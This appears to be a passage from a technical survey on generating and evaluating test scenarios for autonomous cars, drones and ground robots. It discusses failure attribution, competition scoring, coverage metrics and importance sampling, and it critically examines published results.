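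A language model could label each driving scenario by hazard and leave the ordering to a simple rule. *Redefining Crowdsourced Test Report Prioritization* (2024) uses a similar method for ordinary software, where the task is to order bug reports from large groups of outside testers. Language models often failed to return a complete order when the list of reports was long, so the paper's system, LLMPrior, has the model group the reports by type of bug, and a conventional algorithm uses those groups to build the order. LLMPrior outperformed the best earlier method.

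The trained rankers would be hard to beat on speed. RoadFury orders a whole suite in 0.42 seconds, and a SensoDat test takes roughly a minute to simulate. A language model that spent ten seconds on each scenario would add about a sixth to the time needed to run the whole suite. That could be worthwhile for long simulations or for new scenarios without past results, but someone would have to measure whether it is.

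### How NeSy-CSA attributes a failure

Once tests have failed, engineers have to decide which failures to investigate first. *Attribution* is the attempt to identify which features of a scenario caused the failure. *NeSy-CSA* (Chu, He and colleagues, July 2026) presents a neurosymbolic system for this task. The system takes the failed scenario's starting conditions, a record of how everything moved, background knowledge, and earlier runs, both failed and successful.

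A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, first lists possible factors and supplies a small program to calculate each one from a recording. After removing duplicates, the system compares each factor's average in failed and successful runs. It keeps the factor if the difference is statistically significant and larger than half a standard deviation. Suppose closing speed averages 9 metres per second in crashes and 6 in safe runs, with a standard deviation of 4. The difference is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 standard deviations, so closing speed is kept if the difference is also statistically significant. For CARLA, this filter reduced 13 candidates to 3.

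The language model then breaks the analysis into steps, such as finding the moment of closest approach and checking whether the ego vehicle was braking by then. A rule-based checker rejects the plan if a step needs a result that no earlier step produces, or if the result is in the wrong format. The system makes one plan for each type of task and reuses it for every failure.

If a program can calculate and check the answer to a step, the language model assembles that program from basic functions for geometry, timing and logic. It answers the other steps itself, using the scenario data and the results of the earlier steps they depend on. The output is a written conclusion that identifies which scenario parameters are responsible and in which direction to change them. For example, if the conclusion is that the speed was excessive, the system lowers it.

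Chu and colleagues had no known correct answers to compare these conclusions with, so they changed the parameters blamed for each failure by up to 30% of their allowed range, reran the simulation and counted how often the failure disappeared. They used 200 failures in each of four environments and repeated each experiment three times.

| Environment | Best language-model baseline | NeSy-CSA | NeSy-CSA without programmed steps |
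|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 71.33% | 99.50% | 71.33% |
| Group navigation (CoopNavi) | 59.33% | 69.33% | 55.97% |
| Two-legged walking (BipedalWalker) | 80.17% | 87.00% | 79.17% |
| Driving (CARLA) | 53.83% | 61.00% | 52.00% |

The last column shows that without the symbolic part, when the language model handled every step itself, the system did no better than the best baseline in any environment.

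Chu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.32%, measured in percentage points over the mean of three baselines. The lead over the best baseline in each environment averages 13 points. In CARLA the lead is 7 points, about the same as the best baseline's standard deviation between runs, so the advantage for driving is uncertain.

Changing the parameters identified as the cause can make a failure disappear even if the explanation is wrong. Only 200 of the 3,000 CARLA scenarios in the dataset were failures, so a large change to almost any parameter might make a dangerous scenario safe. Changing randomly chosen parameters by the same amount would show how much the attribution helps, but all three baselines in the study used language models to choose the parameters. The explanations also describe the scenario more than the software, so learning that the other car was too fast doesn't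 tell an engineer whether the ego vehicle's perception or its planning failed.

### Grouping failures that share a cause

Chu and colleagues' output could be used to group failures, although they did not do this. Engineers could group failures that have the same blamed parameters and the same direction of change, then investigate one example from each group before looking at the rest. This might show how many separate causes produced Teach-to-Crash's 404 "distinct" crashes per run.

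Grouping failures by cause can also change which order looks best. Suppose four of ten tests fail, three from late braking and one from a missed pedestrian. A risk-based order runs the braking tests at positions 1, 2 and 3 and the pedestrian test at position 9. A varied order runs one braking test first, the pedestrian test second and the other two braking tests at positions 8 and 9. The risk-based order looks better if each failure counts separately, because its failures come at position 3.75 on average rather than 5, but the varied order looks better if failures are grouped by cause, because it reveals both causes by the second test rather than the ninth.

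| Order | APFD counting every failing test | APFD counting each cause once |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | 0.675 | 0.55 |
| Varied | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The risk-based order would score higher in the 2026 contests, which counted every failing test. With the varied order, the engineers would see both faults after two simulations.

Grouping failures by symptom is easier but less reliable. In *Bug2Scenario*, six language models wrote variants of 30 Autoware failures in CARLA, aiming to preserve the original cause of each. Of 180 variants, 94 led to some failure, but human reviewers confirmed the original cause in only 65. When the models were given just the symptom and a summary of the scenario, as a baseline, their variants produced 87 failures, and reviewers confirmed the original cause in 53. The difference between 65 and 53 could be chance (p = 0.104). Both sets included many variants that failed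 without clear evidence of the original cause, so a label such as "collision" could easily put different faults in the same group.

Engineers could check a group by testing whether the parameter change that removed one failure also removes the others. They should also rerun the whole group after repairing the software, because any scenario that still fails may have a different cause.

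## Test generation for drones and ground robots

Roads limit what a test scenario can contain. Cars mostly keep to lanes, junctions come in a few standard shapes, and traffic law gives the test oracle rules to check. A drone in a forest has no lanes or traffic code. Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) argue in *AutonomyLens* that scenario languages such as Scenic and OpenSCENARIO suit settings with clear rules but work poorly in open ones. It is hard to express wind gusts, lost satellite signals, trees that block the camera, and people or animals moving freely in these languages, and many simulators support such conditions only in part.

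Drones fly *missions* instead of routes. A mission is a task, such as searching a canyon for a missing person, usually with waypoints to pass and a place to land. The mission also affects whether a scenario is fair. Suppose a drone with a top airspeed of 12 metres per second is one kilometre from home and has four minutes of battery left. It needs a ground speed of at least 1,000 ÷ 240 = 4.2 metres per second, so it can return against a headwind of up to 7.8 metres per second. In a stronger headwind, no software could fly it home. The test might still be useful if the oracle checked whether the drone turned back early enough or landed safely somewhere else. A language model that picks the wind without knowing the mission can easily write a test with a meaningless verdict.

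### Several language models, one flight

Two of the *AutonomyLens* researchers helped build AutoSimTest, which appeared in January 2025. It divides drone testing among several language model agents, each with its own instructions. One agent writes the scenario, for example a search over wooded hills in gusty wind. Another turns it into simulator settings such as terrain and wind speed. A third writes a mission in the format the flight software accepts, and a fourth analyses the results and helps the developer explore them.

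The researchers tried AutoSimTest on systems that use PX4 and ArduPilot, two popular open-source autopilots. They also assessed each agent separately and asked drone developers for feedback. Scoring the agents separately can make such a system look better than it is, because one faulty step can spoil the test. Even if all four agents produce reasonable outputs, those outputs may not fit together. For example, the mission may take the drone too far downwind to return. A literature search found no study that repeated this evaluation with newer models.

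*AutonomyLens* uses the results of each flight to shape the next scenario. The developer describes what to test, and a language model drafts a structured scenario with the mission's goal, the surroundings, the moving actors and the stressors. Another component translates the approved scenario into commands for a particular simulator, so the developer doesn't have to rewrite it for each one. During the flight, the system records the drone's behaviour and the changing conditions on the same timeline.

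In the paper's example, a drone tracks a missing person through a forested canyon and loses him near dense foliage, in gusty wind with a weak satellite signal. A language model then identifies the relevant moments in the recording and generates a possible explanation and further tests, such as stronger gusts, a different path for the person or an earlier loss of signal. These tests cover other dangerous conditions, but they may not identify why the drone lost him. To find the cause, the developer would also want flights without the gusts, without the foliage or with a good signal. Testing every combination of the three conditions takes eight flights, or 80 if each one is run ten times to allow for random variation.

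Agrawal and colleagues treat everything the language model writes as a draft for a developer to review. Citing the AutoSimTest study, they warn that a model may misread a scenario or give a confident but false diagnosis. They want each explanation to include the time window and signals it is based on, as well as alternative explanations when the evidence is ambiguous. That should make errors easier to spot, although a model can still cite a real gust that didn't cause the failure.

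The design is at an early stage, and the paper reports no experiments with it. The paper's estimate that automation could save 50% to 80% of validation effort comes from interviews with practitioners.

### The drone testing competition

An annual competition that began in 2024 offers something closer to a shared measure. The system under test is PX4-Avoidance, which uses a camera to steer a drone around obstacles. Each test generator receives a fixed mission and places box-shaped obstacles in an area of 70 by 40 metres. The boxes may not overlap or extend beyond the area. Shrinah and Eder (2025) explain in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* that a flight counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

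The fullest account of the scoring is in Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*. In 2025 and 2026, a generator could simulate up to 100 candidates per mission before submitting its tests. The organisers then flew up to 20 of the submitted tests three times each. A flight earns 5 points if the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, 2 points if the closest distance is between 0.25 and 1 metre, and 1 point if it is between 1 and 1.5 metres. The score for a test is

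score = 10 × average points ÷ (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes)

Suppose the drone passes 0.2, 0.8 and 1.2 metres from an obstacle in three flights of four minutes each. The flights earn 5, 2 and 1 points, an average of 2.67. With two obstacles, the score is 26.7 ÷ (4 × 2²) = 1.67. If the generator needed a third obstacle to produce the same flights, the score would drop to 0.74. The formula gives higher scores to short flights and simple scenes, which are also easier for an engineer to diagnose.

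The competition also rewards variety, so a generator cannot win by submitting one good test twenty times. In 2025, the danger ranking had three times the weight of the variety ranking. In 2026, danger counted for half, and variety in the obstacles and variety in the drone's flight paths counted for a quarter each.

### A winner without a language model

Shrinah and Eder's generator won overall in 2025 by exploiting how the drone plans its path. The generator places the first box at an angle across the planned line, with a third of the box's length on one side and two-thirds on the other. The planner tends to keep the drone heading roughly towards the goal, so the drone flies along the shorter part. A second box, perpendicular to the first, stands close behind it and forces the drone into a tight S-shaped turn.

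The generator chooses the remaining dimensions at random and tries each layout in a simplified simulator, which runs the same planner but leaves out most of the physics of flight. The simplified simulator is about ten times as fast as the full one, which can take several minutes per test. The generator runs a layout in the full simulator only if it looks dangerous in the simplified one.

Shrinah and colleagues later replaced the simplified simulator with a small neural network. It takes ten numbers, five for each of two boxes, and predicts how close the drone will come to them. They trained it on one straight flight, then shifted and rotated other missions to match that flight. Across three competition missions, 375 of 900 simulated tests (42%) were dangerous, compared with about 10% for the random generator that had supplied the training data.

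The improvement looks smaller when training is included. Training and checking the network took 2,716 simulations, which brings the total to 3,616. At its hit rate, the random generator would need about 3,840 simulations to find 375 dangerous tests. On these three missions, the network therefore needed about as many simulations as random generation would, but reusing it on many more missions would save more. The comparison is approximate because the two hit rates come from different missions.

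The predictions were also much worse on missions that crossed the obstacle area more than once. The typical error was 0.50 metres on new layouts for the original flight and 0.71 on a mission with one crossing. It rose to 1.35 metres with two crossings and 1.46 with three, which is almost as large as the danger threshold. The network had learned from a single pass, so it could not predict what would happen when the drone came back past the same boxes.

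Shrinah and colleagues compared their method with the 2026 entrants, using the competition's published simulation data. The ranks in this table are added up over the three missions, and lower is better:

| Generator | Tests confirmed dangerous | Danger | Variety of obstacles | Variety of flight paths | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 5.50 |
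| Shrinah and colleagues | 58 of 60 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 9.75 |

This is not the official ranking. Each venue ranks its own entrants, according to the call for entries from ICST, a software testing conference that runs the competition jointly with a workshop called SBFT. Shrinah and colleagues' method produced the most varied obstacles on every mission but came third or fourth for variety in the flight paths, which suggests that moving a box may make a test look different without making the drone do anything new. TLQD produced the most varied flights on every mission, but only about a third of its tests were confirmed as dangerous.

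### Whether language models have entered

A literature search found no language-model generator among the 2025 or 2026 entrants. Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues (2025), in *SBFT tool competition 2025*, count five submissions across the two venues that year. One was Shrinah and Eder's. Another used evolutionary search (Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues, 2025, *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*). TGen-UQ used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning (*TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, 2025).

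The search did not establish how the other two, PALM and OptObstacles, choose their obstacles, or how Intelligent-UAV-Gen and TLQD chose theirs in 2026. One of these four may have used a language model, which is worth checking because Intelligent-UAV-Gen comes first in the table above.

The competition task makes little use of a language model's knowledge, because a test is a short list of sizes, positions and angles. A fast approximate simulator can sort through thousands of them. Language models should have more of an advantage in proposing combinations of events, such as a gust at the moment the satellite signal fails, but the competition's generators can only change the obstacles. A good result in the competition would therefore be little evidence of how well a language model can write the kind of scenario that AutoSimTest and AutonomyLens are meant to produce. Shrinah and colleagues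 plan to combine the two approaches, with a language model proposing layouts and their network predicting which are dangerous.

### HAMERITT and the search for one particular car

Some drone software is neurosymbolic. For example, a neural network may recognise cars in the camera image while a set of rules works out which car is the right one. A simulator that provides only images leaves the rules untested. Keno, Pioch and colleagues (2024) built HAMERITT to fill this gap, as part of a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and describe it in *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy*.

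Each HAMERITT scenario consists of two files. One sets up the simulation, including the weather, the drone's sensors and the paths of cars and people. The other contains the information the drone's software has before take-off: the area to search, the probability that the target is in each part of it, and zones that the drone may not enter. It can also describe the target's surroundings. If several blue Chevrolets are parked in the neighbourhood, for example, the file might specify that the target is the one with a white garage to its right.

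The no-entry zones can have time limits, so a test can stop the drone from following its target for a chosen period. Suppose the target car will be on a certain street between 60 and 90 seconds into the mission. If the test closes that street to the drone for those 30 seconds, and buildings or trees block its view from outside, the drone has to work out where the car will reappear.

HAMERITT can test flying and recognition separately. It tests flying by reporting the target's true location whenever a camera is pointing at it, so a recognition error cannot affect the result. It tests recognition by moving the drone along a safe path that is certain to pass the target. This helps developers find out which part of the software is at fault, which is hard to tell from a failed mission.

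Rules like these need checking as much as generated text does. HAMERITT's definitions measure angles anticlockwise from the direction the target is facing, with left at 90 degrees and right at 270. They put "in front of" at 180 degrees, which is behind the target. This is probably a mistake in the paper, but a program that followed it would confuse front and back every time.

Keno and colleagues generated more than 9,000 variations for an evaluation in a simulated suburb by changing the drone's path and altitude, the weather, the foliage and the camera noise. That count can overstate the variety, since 30 paths, 10 altitudes and 30 kinds of weather would make 9,000 combinations. The paper describes no language model and gives no scores for the software under test. In 2024, the team planned to generate scenarios with Scenic, add PX4 for more realistic flight and test on real drones.

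### Warehouses, homes and robot arms

There is even less evidence for ground robots. A literature search found no published success rates for using language models to generate tests for warehouse, household or manipulation robots. The programme for the May 2026 ICST conference includes related work by Valle, Segura and colleagues on *metamorphic testing* of robots whose AI model turns camera images and verbal instructions directly into movement.

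Metamorphic testing helps testers decide whether a robot failed, by comparing related runs when no one can specify the exact right behaviour. If a robot arm can pick up a cup, for instance, it should still be able to pick it up after someone moves an unrelated plate at the far end of the table. The method doesn't require a language model, though one could suggest changes that should make no difference.

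The right verdict is often unclear for ground robots, as a simple warehouse scenario shows. A robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second when a person steps out from behind a shelf one metre ahead. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² ÷ 2 = 1.58 metres

to stop, so it hits the person. Judged from the moment the person appears, the collision was unavoidable. But a robot travelling at 1.1 metres per second would have stopped in time, and a careful one might slow down at the end of every shelf. Whether it failed depends on whether its requirements include slowing down at blind corners. A language model could write this scenario from a one-line request, but someone still has to decide what the robot owes to people it cannot see.

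### Two research proposals

Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, an agenda that came out of a programme at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They argue that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to state precisely, while individual pixels and sensor readings are too detailed to reason about. They propose working at a level in between, with *scene graphs*, which record the objects in a scene and the relations between them. In the warehouse, a scene graph would include the robot, the shelf, the person and the fact that the shelf hides the person.

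The agenda, published in June 2026, proposes that language models write test scenarios under explicit limits, such as physical properties and rules about which objects can interact. Failures and gaps in the existing tests would then guide the next scenarios, and the oracle would combine rules, physical limits and learned models. The agenda also calls for shared benchmarks, which ground robots clearly need. It gives reasons to expect that symbolic limits will reduce invalid scenarios, but it contains no experiments to measure by how much.

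*NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and more ambitious proposal by some of the same researchers, would use language models to generate crashes and unusual cases missing from existing data, extract formal safety requirements from the results, and build robot software around those requirements. The software would revise its own symbolic programs during operation while still meeting the requirements. The six-step plan ends with use in cars, delivery drones and passenger aircraft.

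Its one early result concerns perception. The researchers trained a neural network to turn videos into scene graphs, using temporal-logic formulas to check whether the graphs matched a description of each video. They report better results than existing methods on three video datasets but give no figures. The experiment supports the idea that logical requirements can help train a network, but it did not involve generated test scenarios or a robot.

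## How much of the space of rare cases is covered

*Coverage* is the share of a chosen set of situations that a test suite contains. The choice of set can change the result more than the tests do. A suite can also reach 100% coverage and still miss a danger that nobody included in the set, which is a common problem with rare cases.

### Single values, pairs and full combinations

Suppose a tester describes scenarios by three factors: the weather (dry, rain or fog), the light (day or night) and what the other car does (cuts in or brakes hard). The suite has three tests:

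| Test | Weather | Light | Other car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Cuts in |
| 2 | Rain | Night | Brakes hard |
| 3 | Fog | Day | Cuts in |

*Single-factor coverage* counts individual values. All seven appear somewhere in the suite, so it is 100%. *Pairwise coverage* counts combinations of two values from different factors, such as fog and night. The suite contains 8 of the 16 possible pairs, or 50%. It has no cut-in at night, for example. It also contains only 3 of the 12 full combinations. If the tester adds snow to the list, every figure falls although the tests are the same:

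| What the tester counts | Original list | List with snow |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 7 of 7 (100%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Pairs | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Full combinations | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |

Pairwise coverage is popular because it needs few tests. Six well-chosen tests would cover all 16 original pairs. With ten factors of five values each, there are 1,125 pairs but nearly ten million full combinations, far too many to run. But a suite that covers every pair can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a cut-in at night in fog.

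### Coverage and valid evidence in WM-Cov

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, combine the two measures. Their method, published in August 2026, is for simulators that generate traffic as the test runs, including *world models*, neural networks that generate the ego vehicle's surroundings and their reaction to it. The score is

coverage = α × (weighted average of single-factor coverages) + (1 − α) × (pairwise coverage)

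The constant α lies between 0 and 1. In the example with three tests, the score is 90% if α is 0.8 and 60% if α is 0.2. The paper gives no value for α, so its scores are useful mainly for comparing selections from the same pool of tests.

The method's six factors are the operating conditions, the type of interaction, the level of risk, the behaviour, the type of failure and the validity of the event. Some of these describe a test's outcome rather than its setup. If a driving system never fails, its tests cover no failure types, so they would score lower than those of a worse system. If the score treats validity like the other factors, a selection could gain coverage by including invalid events.

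To test the method, Cui and colleagues collected 1,219 events from TeraSim, a traffic simulation platform. They judged 690 of them (57%) to be artefacts, meaning that the simulation caused the event. In one kind of artefact, a vehicle makes an emergency stop because the map's roads do not connect. All the artefacts seem to be hard-braking events, since the number of valid failures, 230, equals the number of collisions. The researchers then compared ways of choosing 100 events from the pool:

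| Selection rule | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.236 | 15 | 55 |
| Highest coverage | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

Choosing for coverage alone was barely better than choosing at random, and more than half of the chosen events were worthless as evidence. Choosing by risk found 100 real failures, but they were very similar. WM-Cov's rule, which takes risk, realism, repetition and artefacts into account as well as coverage, found almost as many failures and kept most of the coverage. But it had a large advantage because it penalised events that the researchers had already labelled as artefacts. The experiment shows how useful correct labels are, but it didn't test how easily a tester could produce them.

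In an audit of 141 events, the labels matched exactly in only 41.1% of cases. There was perfect agreement on which events were artefacts. Most of the disagreements were about which failures were duplicates, so any count of distinct failures depends on how duplicates are judged.

Testers can also overestimate coverage by counting the scenarios they requested instead of those the generator produced. Cui and colleagues made 360 requests to DriveArena, a simulator built on a world model, with prompts such as rain at dusk or cyclists in fog at dawn. Two driving systems, UniAD and VAD, controlled the ego vehicle. Only 304 requests led to a complete recording, 174 of 180 for five-second runs and 130 of 180 for 7.5-second runs. In one group of 15 runs, UniAD never responded, so those runs contain no evidence about its driving.

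The paper also proposes that testers stop when recent runs have added little coverage and no new type of failure, and the estimated chance of failure is precise enough. On a pool of events assembled for the experiment, WM-Cov stopped after 66 events, compared with 109 for selection by coverage alone. Such a rule can easily miss rare failures. If testers look at the last 20 runs, a failure that occurs in one run in 100 has an 82% chance of not appearing in any of them. The rule detects that the generator has stopped producing anything new, which may happen long before it has covered all the dangerous situations.

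### Thousands of files from 33 accidents

The number of scenarios in a suite is a poor guide to its coverage. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) started with 387 Californian reports of accidents involving autonomous vehicles. Removing rear-end collisions left 180 reports, and the language model DeepSeek extracted the facts from them. The researchers then grouped similar accidents and kept 33 seed scenarios. Their program split each seed into blocks, such as the weather, another vehicle or one of its manoeuvres. It made several versions of each block and rebuilt the scenario one block at a time, saving every stage as a separate file. This produced 4,373 OpenSCENARIO files from the 33 seeds.

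If the first block has m₁ versions, the second m₂ and so on, a seed produces

m₁ + m₁ × m₂ + m₁ × m₂ × m₃ + …

files. With six blocks and two versions of each, that is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126. With three versions of each, it is 1,092. Ji and colleagues chose two for most blocks and ended up with an average of 133 files per seed. A setting of three could have given them tens of thousands of files from the same 33 accidents.

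The researchers also sorted the files into 1,519 categories, but that number depends on their own rules, which divide each numerical setting into five ranges. Ten ranges would have produced more categories. The suite contains none of the rear-end collisions that made up more than half of the original reports. Leaving them out may be sensible, since a car can often do little about being hit from behind, but it means the suite can't be said to cover the accidents in those reports.

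The variations added tests that the reports alone would not have produced. After removing similar files, Ji and colleagues ran 1,832 scenarios on Autoware in CARLA and recorded 1,788 unexpected behaviours, including 179 collisions and 1,143 abrupt or jerky movements. About 74% of the collisions happened in rain or fog, even though every seed was sunny. To tell whether bad weather made Autoware more likely to crash, a reader would also need the share of all runs that had rain or fog.

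Even a much larger suite can cover conditions unevenly. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) presents 300,000 scenarios written by language models, which vary seven factors, including the road layout, the environment and the driver's behaviour. Easy, medium and hard scenarios are about equally common, but most scenarios take place in daylight, in clear weather and with good visibility. Coverage scores do not reflect this imbalance, because one foggy scenario raises the score as much as 10,000 would. If a fault appears in one of every 50 foggy runs, a single foggy test has a 98% chance of missing it.

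### What studies measure as diversity

*Diversity* is how much the scenarios in a suite differ from one another. Unlike coverage, it can be measured without a list of situations. A suite of two tests, one with a cut-in on a motorway and one with a child running into a side street, is diverse but covers very few situations.

Researchers measure diversity less often than might be expected. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reviewed 91 studies and found more than 160 measures of quality. Many more studies measured realism than diversity. The survey's table of diversity measures lists 18 studies:

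| Type of measure | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | 10 | Distances between vehicles' final positions; spread of collision angles and speeds |
| Distinct types | 5 | Number of different failures; number of clusters |
| Coverage | 4 | Activity inside the driving system's neural network; overlap with recorded traffic |

Of the four studies that measure coverage, two measure how much of the driving system's neural network the tests activate, and two measure how far the generated scenarios overlap with real data. None of them measures what share of a list of traffic situations the tests cover. Song and colleagues searched the literature in April 2025, so the balance may have changed since. One study appears in two rows of the table.

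Zhou and colleagues propose scoring how much of the operational design domain a generator covers by rating it on six criteria: types of road, pedestrians and cyclists, complexity of the road layout, complexity of the interactions, user control, and variety of national traffic rules. Text2Scenario scores 71% and TrafficGen, a neural network trained on recorded traffic, scores 27%. These ratings describe what a generator can apparently produce, not what a particular test suite contains. User control is an odd criterion because it is not a driving condition. The choice of criteria again affects the result. Without the traffic rules criterion, Text2Scenario would score 80%.

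### From 2,295 crashes to 20 scenarios

Crash records offer a less arbitrary list, because every crash in them happened. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, Massachusetts Institute of Technology, June 2026) began with 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Of these records, 1,911 had a readable written account of the crash. The researchers then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because the MetaDrive simulator could reproduce these movements easily. That left 235 crashes, so about 90% of the records were excluded before a language model wrote anything.

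Four factors describe each remaining crash: the type of road (intersection, traffic circle or highway), the presence of a work zone, and the movement of each of the two vehicles. Each combination is a scenario template. Parashar and Fan counted 25 permissible templates, of which 14 occur in the data. They used both the templates and the written accounts to group the 235 crashes into 20 clusters, then generated one scenario per cluster. The clusters represent 11 of the 14 templates.

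| Claim | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the filtered data whose template has a cluster | 206 of 235 | 88% |
| Templates that occur in the filtered data | 11 of 14 | 79% |
| Templates the study permits | 11 of 25 | 44% |
| All combinations of the four factors | 11 of 54 | 20% |
| All reported crashes | 206 of 2,295 | 9% |

The figure of 54 comes from multiplying the listed values (3 × 2 × 3 × 3), and the study does not explain why it permits only 25. The figure of 206 comes from the study's table of vehicle movements, where three combinations totaling 29 crashes have no cluster. In the most common of these, with 16 crashes, the automated vehicle turned right and the other vehicle went straight. Yet a combination that occurred only once, in which the automated vehicle turned right and the other turned left, has its own cluster.

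Using a different list, such as NHTSA's typology of 37 pre-crash situations, would change the result again. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) cites crash statistics in which four broad groups (rear-end, crossing-path, lane-change and road-departure crashes) make up about 81% of police-reported crashes where a light vehicle made the critical move. A suite limited to those groups could be said to cover four-fifths of these crashes while leaving out most of the unusual ones.

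### How closely the 20 scenarios matched the crashes

Parashar and Fan used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to rewrite the accounts in each cluster as one crash that the MetaDrive simulator could stage. The model then turned that text into simulator settings and adjusted them once to bring the vehicles closer together.

The first prompt ruled out rear-end and head-on collisions, so if the original crash was a rear-end collision between two vehicles going straight, the model had to write a different crash with the same template, such as one between vehicles on crossing roads. The template then counted as covered although no scenario tested the original type of crash. For one cluster, the records contained no details of what had happened, and the model invented an account in which another car enters the intersection against its signal, speeds up and then brakes. Parashar and Fan consider this ability to invent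 details useful for filling gaps, but the invented crash, though plausible, is not evidence of anything that happened on a road.

According to the study, 17 of the 20 scenarios matched their templates completely. In two of the other three, the second vehicle moved in the wrong direction, and in the third, the model added a work zone by mistake. GPT-5.2's written accounts were less accurate. Five contradict their own templates, for example by having the automated vehicle go straight when it should turn left, and only one of these five is among the three mismatches the study reported. The simulations for the other four may still match their templates, because the model also received the template when it wrote the settings, but they would then differ from the written accounts. One of the incorrect accounts happens to describe the right-turn combination that the clusters had missed.

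The study tested the *intelligent driver model*, a simple rule that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Its failures therefore reveal little about modern driving software. In four of the 20 scenarios, the first attempt led to a collision, which the study defined as a gap of less than two metres. All four contained a work zone, three because their template required one and the fourth because of a mistake by the language model. The driver model reacted less to traffic cones than to vehicles, so the four collisions may well have a single cause.

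In ten of the other 16 scenarios, the vehicles stayed at least 20 metres apart. The adjustment step brought them closer in 14 of the 16, but only one more scenario ended in a collision. The driver model often braked early, which explains some of the large gaps. Still, a test based on a crash covers that crash poorly if the two cars never come within ten metres of each other.

### From a hit rate to a failure rate

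The four initial collisions in 20 scenarios give a hit rate of 20%, but this does not measure how often the driver model would fail on the road. Work zones appeared in 20% of the tests but in only 9 of the 235 recorded crashes, or 3.8%. If the tests had the same mix as the crash records, and all the work-zone scenarios but no others ended in a collision, the hit rate would be 3.8%. Even that would not be a failure rate for ordinary driving, because the records contain only crashes. Teach-to-Crash's 91% hit rate and STRELGen's share of potential collisions likewise depend on the situations their generators produce.

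Importance sampling can turn such results into a failure rate by correcting for how common each situation is. Suppose a situation makes up 1% of the generated tests but only 0.001% of situations in real driving. The weight is

0.001% ÷ 1% = 0.001

If the suite has 10,000 tests, 100 of them show this situation. Suppose the system fails 40 of the 100. These failures add 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4% to the hit rate, but only 0.4% × 0.001 = 0.0004%, or four in a million, to the estimated failure rate. For a whole suite of n tests, the estimate is

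failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × the sum, over all failed tests, of (real-world probability ÷ probability in the tests)

This works only if the generator has some chance of producing every situation in which the system can fail. A situation the generator never produces adds nothing to the sum, so a gap in coverage makes the system look safer than it is.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a driving test that uses this method. The test starts with simulated traffic that behaves like recorded traffic. At each moment, the program identifies the vehicle most critical to the ego vehicle's safety and makes it more likely to do something dangerous, while all the others drive normally. Because the size of this increase is known, the program can correct for it afterwards and get an unbiased estimate of the crash rate from much less driving.

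The accuracy of the correction depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that both the vehicles' ordinary behaviour and the frequency of dangerous events have to match real driving. Recordings contain few of these events, so the method gives each simulated vehicle a small probability of making various human errors, then adjusts these probabilities over several rounds until each type of crash is about as common in the simulation as in real crash statistics.

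A brief literature search found no language-model generator that supplies such weights. They would be hard to calculate because both the numerator and the denominator are uncertain. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, but the same cut-in can be described in many ways, and the probability of generating it is the sum over all of them. Later steps change these probabilities by repairing some scenarios and discarding others. If the generator also learns from earlier results, the probabilities change during the search.

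In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate how often an AI agent's own random choices lead to a rare event. They evaluated the method on more than 300 events, some with a probability of about one in a billion. A similar method might estimate how often a language model writes a certain kind of scenario, but it would not show how often that scenario occurs on the road.

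Real-world frequencies are uncertain too. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in a single time step at between one in a billion and one in a million. The relative error of an estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of crashes observed. If the true probability is one in 100 million, a billion recorded time steps would contain about ten crashes, and the estimate would typically be off by about 32%. The error would be much larger for any one kind of crash.

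Testers could simplify the task by sorting scenarios into categories, measuring the failure rate in each, and weighting each rate by how common its category is in traffic. Language models could probably do most of the sorting. The estimated failure rate would still be too high if the generated cut-ins were harsher than ordinary ones, as they usually are because testers prompt for dangerous scenarios. Peng and colleagues also argue that a reliable safety evaluation needs a realistic mix of scenes as well as realistic behaviour.

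### Predicting real failures and satisfying regulators

A more direct test of a generator would be whether its scenarios predict failures that later happen on the road. A literature search found no study of this. The closest work, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, checks whether a failure recurs in three simulators but uses no real driving.

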